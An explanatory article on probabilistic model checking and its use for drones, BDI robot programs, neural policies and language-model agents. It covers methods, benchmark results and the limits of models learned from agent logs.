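Quatmann and Katoen found a way to reach the answer sooner. After k rounds, the program has calculated what share of runs have reached the goal and what share are still undecided. At the door, 0.00004 of runs finish in the first round, and three quarters of those succeed. Every later round is the same, so the program can return 0.75 after the first one. In a larger Markov chain, it calculates the success rate among finished runs separately for each undecided starting state. The lowest and highest of these rates bound how often the remaining runs will succeed. The method also works for MDPs, and on their benchmarks it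 was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

Sound methods now take little extra time. On the board game, Volk and colleagues report 0.015 seconds for plain value iteration and 0.018 for optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound and then checks that it is valid. Storm's versions of interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 benchmarks, with no wrong answers. There is little reason to rely on the old stopping rule for a safety claim.

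A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out mistakes in the program that runs it. In mcsta, three supposedly sound methods gave 2, 13 and 12 wrong answers on the same benchmarks. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that bugs in the merging step are partly responsible. An important result is worth checking with two independently written tools. Even if they agree to six decimal places, the answer is only that precise for the model, whose input probabilities may be uncertain in the second decimal place.

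### Sampling runs instead

**Statistical model checking** simulates the model many times and counts how often the property holds. The program needs to store only the current state of each run, so it could handle the two-drone search with its 9.2 trillion states. The formula for repeated missions, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), also applies to simulated runs. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore requires 18,445 runs, regardless of the model's size. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many, or about 1.84 million.

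Each run also has to end, which is easy to arrange if the query has a step limit. Without one, the program can't determine whether a run that hasn't reached the goal would reach it later. A simulated robot at the blocked door, for example, waits 25,000 seconds on average before anything happens.

#### Rare failures

Suppose a drone has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal failure on each mission. In 18,445 runs, there is a 98% chance of seeing no failure at all. The estimate would be zero, with an error of up to 0.01, ten thousand times the true risk. Estimating the risk to within 10% of its value would take about 384 million runs. An exhaustive calculation avoids this problem because it includes rare transitions in the same way as common ones.

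Two main methods make sampling more efficient. **Importance sampling** makes failure more likely in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If the program raises the chance of a crash from one in a million to one in ten, it counts each crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. **Importance splitting** copies any run that gets close to failure, so more of the simulation time goes to dangerous situations, and it doesn't change the probabilities within the simulation.

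These methods can estimate very small probabilities quickly and accurately. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested them on a model of three connected queues, where the probability that the second queue grows to six before it empties is 9.23 in ten billion. DFTRES, a tool that uses importance sampling, estimated this probability to within 0.1% in one minute.

The same tool failed on a similar question about the same model, the probability that the second queue reaches six within 565 units of time. The true value is 90 in a billion. After 30 minutes, DFTRES estimated 13 in a billion, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 18. Two tools that use splitting came close to the true value. Importance sampling probably concentrated on some routes to failure and missed others that mattered more. A narrow confidence interval is therefore weak evidence on its own when the tool has changed the probabilities,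 and a second method is a useful check.

#### Unresolved choices

A simulator has to settle every choice, so it needs a strategy before it can run an MDP. Some tools choose at random. In the busy corridor with five tries, random choices give a crash rate of 12.4%, but "always fast" crashes in 16.5% of runs. Somebody who relied on the random result would wrongly accept the claim that the robot crashes in at most 15% of runs whatever strategy it follows.

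Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* describes exhaustive analysis of such choices as a major advantage over simulation. An analyst could simulate each of the corridor's five-try plans separately, but the number of plans doubles with every extra try. Some newer methods use early runs to decide which strategies to sample next. This can find a bad strategy quickly, but proving that no worse one exists still requires bounds on all the others.

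### When the robot cannot see its own state

In an ordinary MDP, the robot always knows which state it is in. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and opening the wrong door ends the mission. If the model's state includes the parcel's location, the maximum probability of success is 1, because the best strategy always opens the correct door, but a real robot that can't see through doors would succeed only half the time.

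A **partially observable MDP**, or POMDP, fixes this by specifying what the robot observes in each state. The robot's strategy may use only its past observations and actions. Suppose the robot has a sensor that indicates the correct door 80% of the time, with independent errors, and each reading takes one action. With two actions, the robot can take one reading and open the indicated door, succeeding with probability 0.8. With four, it can take three readings and open the door indicated by the majority, which raises the probability to 0.896.

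The robot bases its decisions on its **belief**, the probability it should assign to each possible state given what it has observed. One reading in favour of the left door raises the probability of "left" from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. The program can treat each belief as a state of a new, fully observable MDP and apply the usual recursion to it. But this MDP may have infinitely many states, as it does here if the robot can keep taking readings.

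With a limit of k steps, the robot can reach only finitely many beliefs, so the program can always compute the answer in principle. But if the robot has three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 3.7 quadrillion histories of 20 steps. Many may lead to the same belief, as in the two-door example, where only the difference between the numbers of "left" and "right" readings matters. In other models, far fewer histories lead to the same belief.

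Without a step limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some strategy reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. Tools therefore compute a lower and an upper bound, and no tool can close the gap between them for every model.

The board game shows how much the difficulty varies. Volk and colleagues hid the trees from the players, who saw only which kinds of fruit were still available. Storm's two bounds agreed to five decimal places, and the players did as well as before, because they could count the fruit as they picked it. In another version, somebody secretly steals fruit before the game starts. Storm took much longer to compute the best probability of winning this version, which is 0.660, compared with 0.666 if the players can see the trees.

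Much smaller problems can be harder. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three tools, each on a different small benchmark, with a limit of one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory. PRISM approximates the set of beliefs with a grid of sample points. On a robot-navigation problem only four cells long, it ran out of time or memory once the grid became moderately fine. The tests used default settings, and adjusting them usually improves the results.

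The third tool, PAYNT, searches for a controller with a fixed, small amount of memory. With any given controller, the model is an ordinary Markov chain, so the controller's probability of success is easy to compute, although a better controller may exist. On another four-cell problem, adding a little memory greatly improved the controller, but adding more made little further difference. PAYNT ran out of time when it searched for controllers with more than five memory states.

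## What has it shown for drones and other robots?

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and their collaborators have used quantitative verification to find better plans for the search drone that Hoffmann and colleagues modelled. In the model, the plans save a lot of time and make success more likely. In a detailed flight simulation, one of them still saved time, but the drone completed fewer missions. Another Glasgow group has checked the programs that choose a robot's next task and found faults that would make some missions certain to fail.

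### When should a drone recharge?

The drone searches a grid for objects and carries each one to a depot. Under its original rule, it sweeps the grid row by row and returns to base whenever the battery falls below a fixed level. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) keeps the sweep but lets the drone recharge at any point in the search. It uses PRISM to find the strategy with the shortest expected mission time for six layouts of the base, the depot and two objects on a 7×4 grid.

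In the first layout, the expected mission time fell from 285.8 to 138.0 units, and the probability of success rose from 0.949 to 0.975. Across the six layouts, the expected time fell by 39% to 60%. The probability of success was 0.948 to 0.962 under the fixed rule and 0.970 to 0.987 under the computed strategies.

The computed strategies save time by recharging the drone when it is already close to base. A drone that recharges only at a fixed battery level may have to return from the far end of the grid, then fly all the way back to resume its search. *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis* (Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues, 2020) describes a layout in which the drone finds its first object one row and one column from the base. It takes the object to the base, recharges although the battery isn't low, and then flies on to the depot. Under the computed strategies,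 the drone recharges about once per mission on average, compared with about twice under the fixed rule.

Shorter missions succeed more often because the drone can lose a rotor at any moment. The probability of failure divided by the expected mission time is between 0.015% and 0.019% per unit of time for both controllers in every layout, so almost all of the gain in reliability seems to come from spending less time in the air. Speed and reliability wouldn't go together like this if the drone saved time by flying more dangerously, as the corridor robot does with its fast action.

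The comparison probably overstates what a real drone would gain. PRISM computed each strategy for one layout with known object positions, so the strategy can time its recharging to suit objects the drone hasn't found yet. In the layout with the largest saving, the drone recharges 0.2 times per mission instead of once. A drone that didn't know how soon it would find the objects couldn't safely skip so many recharges.

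### Searching without knowing where the objects are

Giaquinta and colleagues next let the drone choose its route. They had to hide the objects from it, because otherwise the best strategy would be to fly straight to them. A partially observable MDP would be the natural model, but PRISM's prototype for such models couldn't handle the problem.

They used an ordinary MDP instead and gave every unexplored cell an equal chance of containing an object, m/n when m objects remain in n unexplored cells. With one object in a grid of 12 cells, the first cell has a 1/12 chance of containing it, and after six empty cells the next has a 1/6 chance. The model already records which cells the drone has searched, so it doesn't need a separate belief about where the object is. This works only if the drone never overlooks an object. With a less reliable camera, a searched cell might still contain one.

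Recording the searched cells makes the models very large, and giving the drone more choices makes them larger still:

| What the strategy controls | Grid | Objects | States | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route and recharging | 5×4 | 1 | 5.3 million | 15 s |
| Route and recharging | 6×4 | 2 | 149.7 million | 515 s |
| The same, with sensor power | 4×4 | 2 | 54.5 million | 182 s |
| Two drones | 5×4 | 1 | 293 million | 1,069 s |
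| Two drones, with idling | 5×4 | 1 | 691 million | 14,671 s |

These times are from Giaquinta and colleagues. For the 6×4 model, Fraser and colleagues give 5,140 seconds.

In the sensor-power model, the drone can switch its search sensors to a low-power mode when it only needs to cross a cell. On the 4×4 grid with two objects, this reduced the expected mission time from 38.6 to 30.6 units. It also let the drone search for a single object with a battery of 18 units instead of 24. But the model grew from 0.86 million to 54.5 million states. Fraser and colleagues later tried a simple rule that a designer might well have guessed, which was to use low power over cells the drone had already searched and on the way back to base. It gave the same results as the computed strategies, so no strategy could improve on it.

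A second drone cut the expected time on the 5×4 grid by 30%, from 29.2 to 20.4 units. Letting one drone wait at base when it had nothing useful to do reduced power use and wear but didn't save any more time, and checking that model took about four hours. The cells are half a metre wide, so these models cover an area of only 2.5 by 2 metres.

In one of the computed strategies, the drone has two cells left to search, but it searches one and then moves away from the other. It does this because the model combines searching a cell and moving to the next one in a single action. The drone has to choose its direction before it learns whether the object is there, and moving towards the base saves time if it is. A real drone would look first, so Fraser and colleagues changed this before they used a strategy in the flight simulation, making the drone move on only if it finds nothing.

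### Back in the flight simulation

The simulation includes the drone's flight dynamics, its camera, a grasping arm and random faults. PRISM supplies the strategy as a list of states with the best action for each. To decide where to search next, the simulated drone's controller converts the exact position and battery charge into the nearest state in the model and looks up the action. Fraser and colleagues removed the states the drone could never reach by following the strategy, which shortened the list from about 400 million entries to about 4,000.

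The shorter list caused a problem. The planning model leaves out the simulation's random faults, so a fault can put the drone in a situation that isn't on the list. This happened in 332 of 4,000 simulated missions. Fraser and colleagues considered two responses: counting the mission as a failure, or having the drone fall back on the row-by-row sweep. The results are for a 5×5 grid with three objects:

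| | Sweep only | Computed strategy, no fallback | Computed strategy, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 69.7% | 63.3% | about 67% |
| Average time (seconds) | 178.4 | 139.1 | 139.1 |
| Average battery use | 100.1 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Failed through a rotor fault | 3.3% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Failed through a missed object | 24.9% | 34.0% | 28.9% |

The paper gives 63.3% as the success rate both with and without the fallback. This can't be right, because the drone completed 47% of the 332 missions in which it fell back on the sweep. Those completed missions raise the total to about 67%, and the paper's failure rates lead to the same figure.

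Even with the fallback, the computed strategy completed fewer missions than the simple sweep, though it used 22% less time and 25% less battery charge. Rotor faults were rarer, as the model would suggest, but the drone missed objects more often. After falling back, the drone may search some areas twice and leave others unsearched. This can't fully explain the missed objects, because the drone also missed an object in 28% of the missions that never needed the fallback. The route may also contribute, since the sweep's designers spaced its passes so that the camera's views overlap.

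Fraser and colleagues asked PRISM only for the shortest expected mission. A multi-objective query could also have required a minimum probability of success, which they suggest as future work. This would have helped only if the planning model also included the faults and the camera's missed detections.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. If the drone can be sent out again, the computed strategy would complete about 17 missions per hour of flying, compared with 14 for the sweep. In a rescue, finishing 40 seconds sooner does not justify leaving somebody behind.

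To cover a 10×10 grid, Fraser and colleagues divided it into four 5×5 quarters around a central base and used mirror images of the same strategy in each. This took 28% less time and used 33% less battery charge than a conventional search. With the same correction for the fallback, the success rate was about 62%, compared with 63.5% for the conventional search, a difference that chance could easily explain. The conventional search was an inward spiral, which starts at the outer edge even though the base is in the middle. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their strategies only with simple searches, and a better conventional route might remove some of the advantage.

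### Has anyone checked the results on real robots?

Neither of these drone papers reports flying a real drone with a computed strategy. Lahijanian and colleagues drove a real rover under a computed schedule, but too few times to check its collision risk. Zhao and colleagues' underwater robot existed only in simulation.

Fraser and colleagues report that, for the drone with fixed rules, the simulation's results fell between the lowest and highest values from the model. This suggests that the simplification introduced little error, but the model's fault probabilities came from the same simulation, so any error in them would affect both sets of results. As a warning, they also cite the California Institute of Technology's entry in a 2007 race for driverless cars, which was disqualified because of a problem that thousands of hours of simulation and more than 3,000 miles of field tests had not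 revealed.

If a new recharging strategy halves a drone's mission time, a few dozen real flights should be enough to show it. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 5.1% to 2.5% would take roughly 850 flights with each controller, for an 80% chance of success.

### Programs with beliefs, goals and plans

A designer can also use quantitative verification to check the program that makes a robot's decisions. **Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents** are programs that keep a record of their beliefs about the world, their desires (tasks they have to deal with) and their intentions (plans they have started to carry out). A programmer writes the plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a condition that the beliefs must satisfy and a series of steps. For example, when a product is waiting and there is still plenty of time, a packing robot's plan might be to wrap the product in a cheap bag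 and move it to storage.

A BDI agent can alternate between the steps of several plans. Two plans that work separately may fail when the agent mixes their steps in certain orders, and ordinary tests are unlikely to cover every order.

*Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) turns such a program into an MDP. Each state contains the waiting tasks, the current beliefs and the partly completed plans. The MDP's actions are the choices the programmer left open: which task to take up, which plan to use, and which unfinished plan to continue. The robot's physical actions have probabilistic outcomes, because a bag may break or a gripper may slip. BigraphER computes all the reachable states, and PRISM or Storm then evaluates the queries.

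### A robot that packs products before they spoil

The group's first study, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, compared rules that a programmer might write by hand. A robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage. One spoils after 8 steps of the program unless the robot has wrapped it, and the other after 12. Cheap bags work only if there is enough time left, and they fail one time in ten. Expensive bags never fail. With the robot always choosing its preferred bag, the results were:

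| Rule for choosing which product to work on next | Both succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first | 0 | 0.10 |
| First come, first served | 0 | 0.10 |
| One step on each in turn | 0 | 1 |
| At random, favouring urgent products | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| The same, but wrapping before moving | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| The same, also allowing for the steps still needed | 0.97 | 0 |

Taking turns lets both products spoil every time. Working on the most urgent product first always loses the other one, because the robot carries the first product to storage while the second is still waiting for a bag. Varying the choice of bag made little difference and raised the best result only to 0.98. In *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues extended the study to the choice of when to take up a new task, and again found that the choice of bag mattered much less than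 the order of work.

The zeros in this table are stronger evidence than the drone's percentages. They follow from the deadlines and the number of steps, so they would still be zero even if the bags' failure rate were wrong.

The best rule also seemed to tolerate unreliable bags. When the failure rate of the cheap bags rose from 10% to 90%, the chance of packing both products fell by no more than 20%, partly because the robot often reached a product too late to use a cheap bag and had to use an expensive one. A company that adopted the rule for its reliability would therefore spend more on bags.

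In the 2023 study, the programmer no longer had to think of the rules, because the model checker searched every possible order of work, with deadlines of 10 and 14 steps. Wrapping and moving a product each failed 10% of the time with an expensive bag and 30% with a cheap one. The highest probability of packing both products was 0.6561, which is 0.9⁴, since all four operations have to succeed. The robot achieves this by wrapping the more urgent product, then wrapping the other, and then moving them. The lowest probability was 0, which means that with some orders of work the robot never packs both products.

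If the robot uses a cheap bag for one product, the highest probability of packing both falls by 26 percentage points to 0.9² × 0.7², or 0.3969. A cheap bag is therefore worth using only if it saves more than about a quarter of the value of a completed pair. The robot doesn't have time to use cheap bags for both products. Archibald and colleagues also used PRISM to compute the Pareto frontier between packing both products and using a cheap bag. They say it is unclear how a designer should interpret the randomised strategies on the frontier.

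### A rover that never does its experiments

The same paper describes a rover that has to visit two sites, do an experiment at each and return to base. The mission's lowest probability of success is 0, even though every movement succeeds. The rover can drive to the first site, switch to its other task before doing the experiment, drive to the second site and switch back again. The programming language discards plans that have failed, so the rover eventually has no plan left for moving.

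Storm found a strategy with the highest possible probability of success, 1, but it included unnecessary journeys because these don't reduce that probability. Archibald and colleagues then assigned a penalty to travel and minimised the expected total. The resulting strategy was to finish the work at each site in turn and then go home.

The expected-cost query works here only because the rover's movements never fail. It is useless for the packing robot, whose expected cost is infinite because the robot may never reach its goal. Counting the cost only until the mission ends would give a low cost to a strategy that fails early, so the analyst would also have to limit the probability of failure.

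### What if the robot's beliefs are uncertain?

In these programs, an agent either holds a belief or doesn't. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) gives each belief two numbers, the weight of the evidence for it and the weight of the evidence against it. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger.

One example is a submarine that has to find a pipeline, survey it and send a report, choosing a depth for each stage. Close to the seabed, it finds the pipeline with probability 0.9 but is more likely to catch seaweed in its thrusters. Higher up, the thrusters survive the survey with probability 0.9, and the report arrives with the same probability. The best strategy is to search near the seabed, then survey and report from higher up.

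This strategy completes the program with probability 0.81, but the probability that the submarine ends up believing it has found the pipeline, has working thrusters and has sent its report is only 0.73. The program counts the last stage as complete once the submarine has tried to send the report, even if the message never arrives. A designer who relied on the probability of completing the program would therefore overestimate how often the operators receive a report. The 0.73 figure also describes only the submarine's beliefs, which could be wrong, and the model does not separately track whether they are true.

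The weights can matter as much as the probabilities. The lowest probability of completing the program is 0 because the submarine starts with evidence of weight 3 against having found the pipeline, and a successful search from high up adds only 3 in favour. With this tie, the submarine never believes that it has found the pipeline, so it never begins the survey. If the initial weight were 2, the lowest probability would be 0.24. The weights in the example are illustrative, so anyone using this method on a real submarine would need evidence for them as well as for the probabilities.

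The group's CAN-verify tool automatically translates the program into a model and accepts questions in a fixed form of English, so the programmer doesn't need to know temporal logic. Building the model takes much longer than querying it. For the submarine, building the model took 170 seconds and the query took less than one second. For a drone that checks patches of wetland for flooding, the building time grew exponentially with the number of patches, from a few seconds to a few hours, while each query took less than a hundredth of a second.

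## Can it be applied to learned policies and language-model agents?

It can, but the meaning of the result depends on where the model of the environment comes from. If engineers already have one, they can combine it with the actions that a neural network or language model chooses, and check the resulting Markov chain exactly. But most language-model agents work in environments that nobody has modelled, such as a company's code or customer accounts. Analysts then have to learn the model from logs of what the agent did.

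### Asking the policy what it would do

A trained policy maps states to actions, so a program can check its behaviour without examining its internals. The program queries the policy for an action in the starting state, uses the MDP to find the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for every new state until none is left. The result is the induced Markov chain, which contains only the states this policy can reach.

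*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with language models. For each state, the tool gives the model a prompt that describes the situation and asks for one action. It extracts the action from the reply and adds the possible next states to the chain. Storm then analyses the finished chain. In the Frozen Lake task, a robot crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The other tasks are driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading shares without going bankrupt.

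They tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and compared them with networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The table gives the probability of failure in each task:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Robot falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
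| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is what results if the robot always tries to go up. The robot slides back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes, and never reaches the goal. The other zeros could be misleading too. A trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt, and the taxi prompt doesn't mention passengers, so a taxi that never runs out of fuel may never carry anyone. A query about reaching the goal would have exposed such policies.

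The comparison also favours reinforcement learning because those networks had trained on these tasks, while the language models got one short prompt that Gross and colleagues had not tried to optimise.

The method needs one reply from the language model for every reachable state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Even at one second per reply, a problem with a million reachable states would take nearly 12 days.

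The results are exact only if the language model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seed, and sees only the current state. Deployed agents usually choose their words partly at random and keep a record of the conversation. Randomness is easier to handle than memory, because if the analyst knows how likely each reply is, the chain can weight the outcomes of each action accordingly. An agent that remembers may act differently in the same state, so the states would have to include whatever it remembers.

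### Policies written by a language model

A language model can also write a policy in advance. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) has a language model read the MDP and the requirement, then write out every weight of a small neural network without any training. Storm checks the network, and if the network fails, the language model can revise it. The network doesn't change after the final check, so the result applies to exactly the policy that will run.

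Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, achieved the highest possible probability on the first attempt in all 18 runs on three tasks. On Frozen Lake, that is a 0.822 chance of reaching the goal. Both had the full model of each task and could plan, so this doesn't show that they would do as well when choosing one action at a time from a short prompt. Frozen Lake is also a well-known benchmark, so they may have seen solutions to it.

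The failures in this study show what model checking adds to ordinary testing. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in only 37.9% of states. After the language model corrected it against a list of best actions, it chose the best action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0. Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never enters, and a single wrong action can make every run fail if it occurs in a state that every run passes through. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network.

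Gross also took six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four completed all three with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The earlier check couldn't have shown this difference, because the two-job model ends when the second job is done.

### When there are too many states to list

Querying a network for one action at a time works whatever the network's size, but only if a program can list the states. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) instead use abstraction with refinement, which groups the states by simple conditions on their variables. A solver finds which actions the network could choose in at least one state in each group, and the method uses these actions to calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm.

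The evaluation covered 32 combinations of a planning task and a neural policy, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. The program finished 16 of them. For one policy that stacks four blocks, the worst-case probability of an unsafe result is between 17% and 19%. For ten of the 16, this probability is at least 95%, so the method mostly identified unsafe policies. In some of the unfinished cases, the program could only place the probability between 10% and 100%, which is of little use to a designer.

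General-purpose model checkers did far worse, solving only one of the 32, when Vinzent and colleagues encoded the network as part of the model. The new method still has to analyze the inside of the network, though, and these networks had only two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each. Language models have billions of parameters, so an analyst has to rely on querying them.

### When a network reads the camera

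In many robots, the controller is conventional and the neural network only interprets camera images. For example, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network uses an image of an airport taxiway to estimate how far the aeroplane is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The controller steers using these estimates.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the camera and network with a table of errors. For each true position, they count how often the network gives each estimate on a set of test images, and use these frequencies as the chain's probabilities. When the aeroplane was centred and straight, the network was nearly always right in bright light, but in the dark it reported that the aeroplane was turned to one side 621 times and that it was straight only 499 times.

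They therefore built one chain for bright conditions and another for dark ones, and computed the probability of straying too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps each:

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model from all the images | 30.7% |

The pooled model's error probability is ten times too high for an airport that operates only in daylight and far too low for one that operates at night.

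To join the stretches, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by the probability of an error from every starting position and by where the aeroplane is likely to end up if there is no error. Computing these summaries took about 80 seconds, and a program can then combine them in any order with little extra work.

A designer may not know the order or number of stretches in advance. Suppose every kind of stretch, if the aeroplane starts it in good enough alignment, has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aeroplane in good enough alignment for the next. Then k stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 1%, this is about 18% for 20 stretches. The bound is usually pessimistic because it treats every stretch as the worst kind.

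Within a stretch, however, the model can underestimate the risk of failure. It draws a new estimate at each step, as if the network's mistakes were independent, but consecutive camera images look alike. Suppose that 10% of estimates are wrong and that three wrong ones in a row take the aeroplane off course. If mistakes are independent, this happens in one group of three estimates in a thousand. If a shadow or a worn line causes the mistakes and stays in view, the rate could be nearly one in ten. Using separate models for bright and dark conditions accounts for only one such cause.

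### Learning the model from an agent's logs

Most language-model agents have no MDP to start from. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds one while the agent works. Its example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools, such as tools for searching the code or writing a fix. A developer first defines a few states, such as "understand the bug", "collect information", "try to fix the bug", "fixed" and "failed". Each tool call then becomes a transition, recorded as the state before the call, the tool, and the state after it.

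The tools are the MDP's actions, and the probabilities come from counts, as with the corridor robot's logs. After each update, Storm computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. Koohestani suggests a person could step in when the probability is low, and that a very high number of cycles may mean the agent is stuck in a loop. The paper explains how to compute these figures but reports no values for RepairAgent.

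Defining the states by hand takes work, and the developer has to revise them whenever the agent's tools or memory change. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) present *TriCEGAR* as the next step. It learns the states from the logs. At every tool call, it records a snapshot of chosen variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each leaf becomes a state.

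The program chooses the questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next. Suppose an agent reads a file after 50 of 100 snapshots and writes one after the other 50. The uncertainty about its next tool is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Asking whether the agent has already written a file might split the snapshots into two groups of 50, with 45 leading to reading in one group and 45 leading to writing in the other. This lowers the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the program keeps the question in the tree.

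With this choice, nobody has to label the runs as good or bad, but the next tool can be a poor predictor of the outcome. An agent that always runs the tests after writing a patch will do so whether the patch is right or wrong. Predicting the next tool therefore doesn't require the tree to separate the two situations, although the probability of success differs greatly between them. Koohestani and colleagues mention that the tree could instead separate snapshots by whether the run later went wrong, which would suit safety questions better but needs labelled runs.

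Their test used 1,000 traces of randomised file operations and another 1,000 with inserted anomalies, such as very long runs or an unusual balance of reading and writing. The program found both kinds but also raised many false alarms about the balance, which suggests that some states still combined different behaviours. The name refers to a procedure, not yet built, that would split such states automatically by analysing misleading results from the model checker. The test provides little evidence about agents doing real work.

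### Best choices or actual choices?

AgentGuard and TriCEGAR both query the model for the maximum probability of success, and TriCEGAR also queries it for the minimum probability of failure. An MDP does not specify which tool the agent will choose, so these queries give the probability for an agent that always chooses the best one. They do not account for how often the real agent chooses each tool. In Koohestani's example, RepairAgent follows a hypothesis with a search of the code 75% of the time and a search for similar function calls the other 25%.

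The busy corridor from the earlier sections shows how much this can matter. Suppose a language model controls the robot and chooses the careful action in 75% of tries and the fast one in 25%. Mixing the two actions in these proportions gives each try a 0.35 chance of reaching the goal, a 0.04 chance of a crash and a 0.61 chance of another try. Over five tries, the results are:

| | Reaches goal | Crashes |
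|---|---|---|
| Best possible choices | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| The robot's actual choices | 82.2% | 9.4% |
| Worst possible choices | 79.5% | 16.5% |

A dashboard with TriCEGAR's two queries would show 86.5% and 5.3%. No single strategy achieves both figures, and this robot doesn't achieve either of them. If the organisation allows crashes in at most 8% of runs, the displayed 5.3% would be within the limit even though the robot's actual crash rate exceeds it.

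Koohestani and colleagues describe the open choices as uncertainty about how the agent selects its tools, and the two figures as conservative indicators of risk. This is reasonable for raising alarms, because if even the best choices lead to failure in 20% of runs, the agent will fail at least that often and somebody should intervene. But a low minimum doesn't show that the agent is reliable. It can even be zero for a bad agent, because an agent that keeps reading files forever never fails unless the developer counts an exhausted budget as a failure.

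A safety claim needs either the maximum probability of failure or the probability under the agent's actual choices. But the maximum can be uninformative. Another of AgentGuard's queries computes the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix. If other tools are always available, the worst possible agent never calls the fix-writing tool, so the result is 1 regardless of how often the real agent calls it.

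The chain of the agent's observed behaviour is therefore the better model for predicting what the agent will do. It needs no extra data, because the logs already record how often the agent chose each tool. The maximum is useful when the agent's tool choices might change, for instance after an update to the language model.

Even the maximum isn't a true worst case if the model comes from one agent's logs. Suppose an agent deletes files only after making a backup, and the states don't record whether a backup exists. Deletion then looks harmless in the model, and a query for the most harmful strategy won't find the danger. Best cases can be wrong in a similar way. If a repair agent writes a fix only when it has located the fault, and 80% of its fixes work, the best strategy in the model may be to write a fix immediately, with a predicted success rate of 80%. If an agent had located the fault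 only half the time and its guesses never worked, it would succeed in about 40% of cases.

### A chain of what the agent does

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain, which leaves no choices open, to the agent's observed behaviour. Its tool, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states, counts the transitions and adds two final states for success and failure. The main result is the probability of success within d steps, with an interval for the uncertainty from limited data.

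The tool adds 1 to every count so that unseen transitions don't get probability zero. With eight states, a state visited ten times without a failure gets a failure probability of 1/20, or 5%, whereas TriCEGAR would give it zero.

An analyst can use the same curve to calculate two common benchmark scores, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds in 72% of attempts, the scores for five attempts are 99.8% and 19%, provided that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the agent instead always succeeds on 72% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both scores are 72%, so an analyst should not calculate them from an average success rate over tasks of different difficulty.

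On seven controlled sets of agent traces, the authors fitted a chain to half of each set and compared it with the other half. The predicted probability of success within d steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. This is encouraging, but an error of 5.3 points is large when estimating the probability of a rare harm, and tests on raw traces from established benchmarks for coding and customer-service agents remain to be done.

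### Memory and changing prompts

A language-model agent usually sees much of its earlier conversation when it chooses the next step. A Markov model with few states leaves out most of this history, so its assumption that the next step depends only on the current state may not hold. For instance, an agent that has failed to fix a bug five times may be in the same state as one making its first attempt.

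The usual reply is that the state can include whatever matters. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for agents with limited memory, whose possible sequences of steps a finite-state machine can describe. If the agent can read and write unlimited external memory, some questions about it become undecidable. In practice, a shortage of data limits the size of the state long before undecidability matters. A state that contained the whole conversation would satisfy the Markov assumption, but no two runs would visit the same state, so there would be no repeated transitions from which to estimate probabilities. Even small states can require a lot of data. With 25 kinds of step, a model whose state is the last step has 625 transition probabilities to estimate, and including the last two steps raises that to 15,625.

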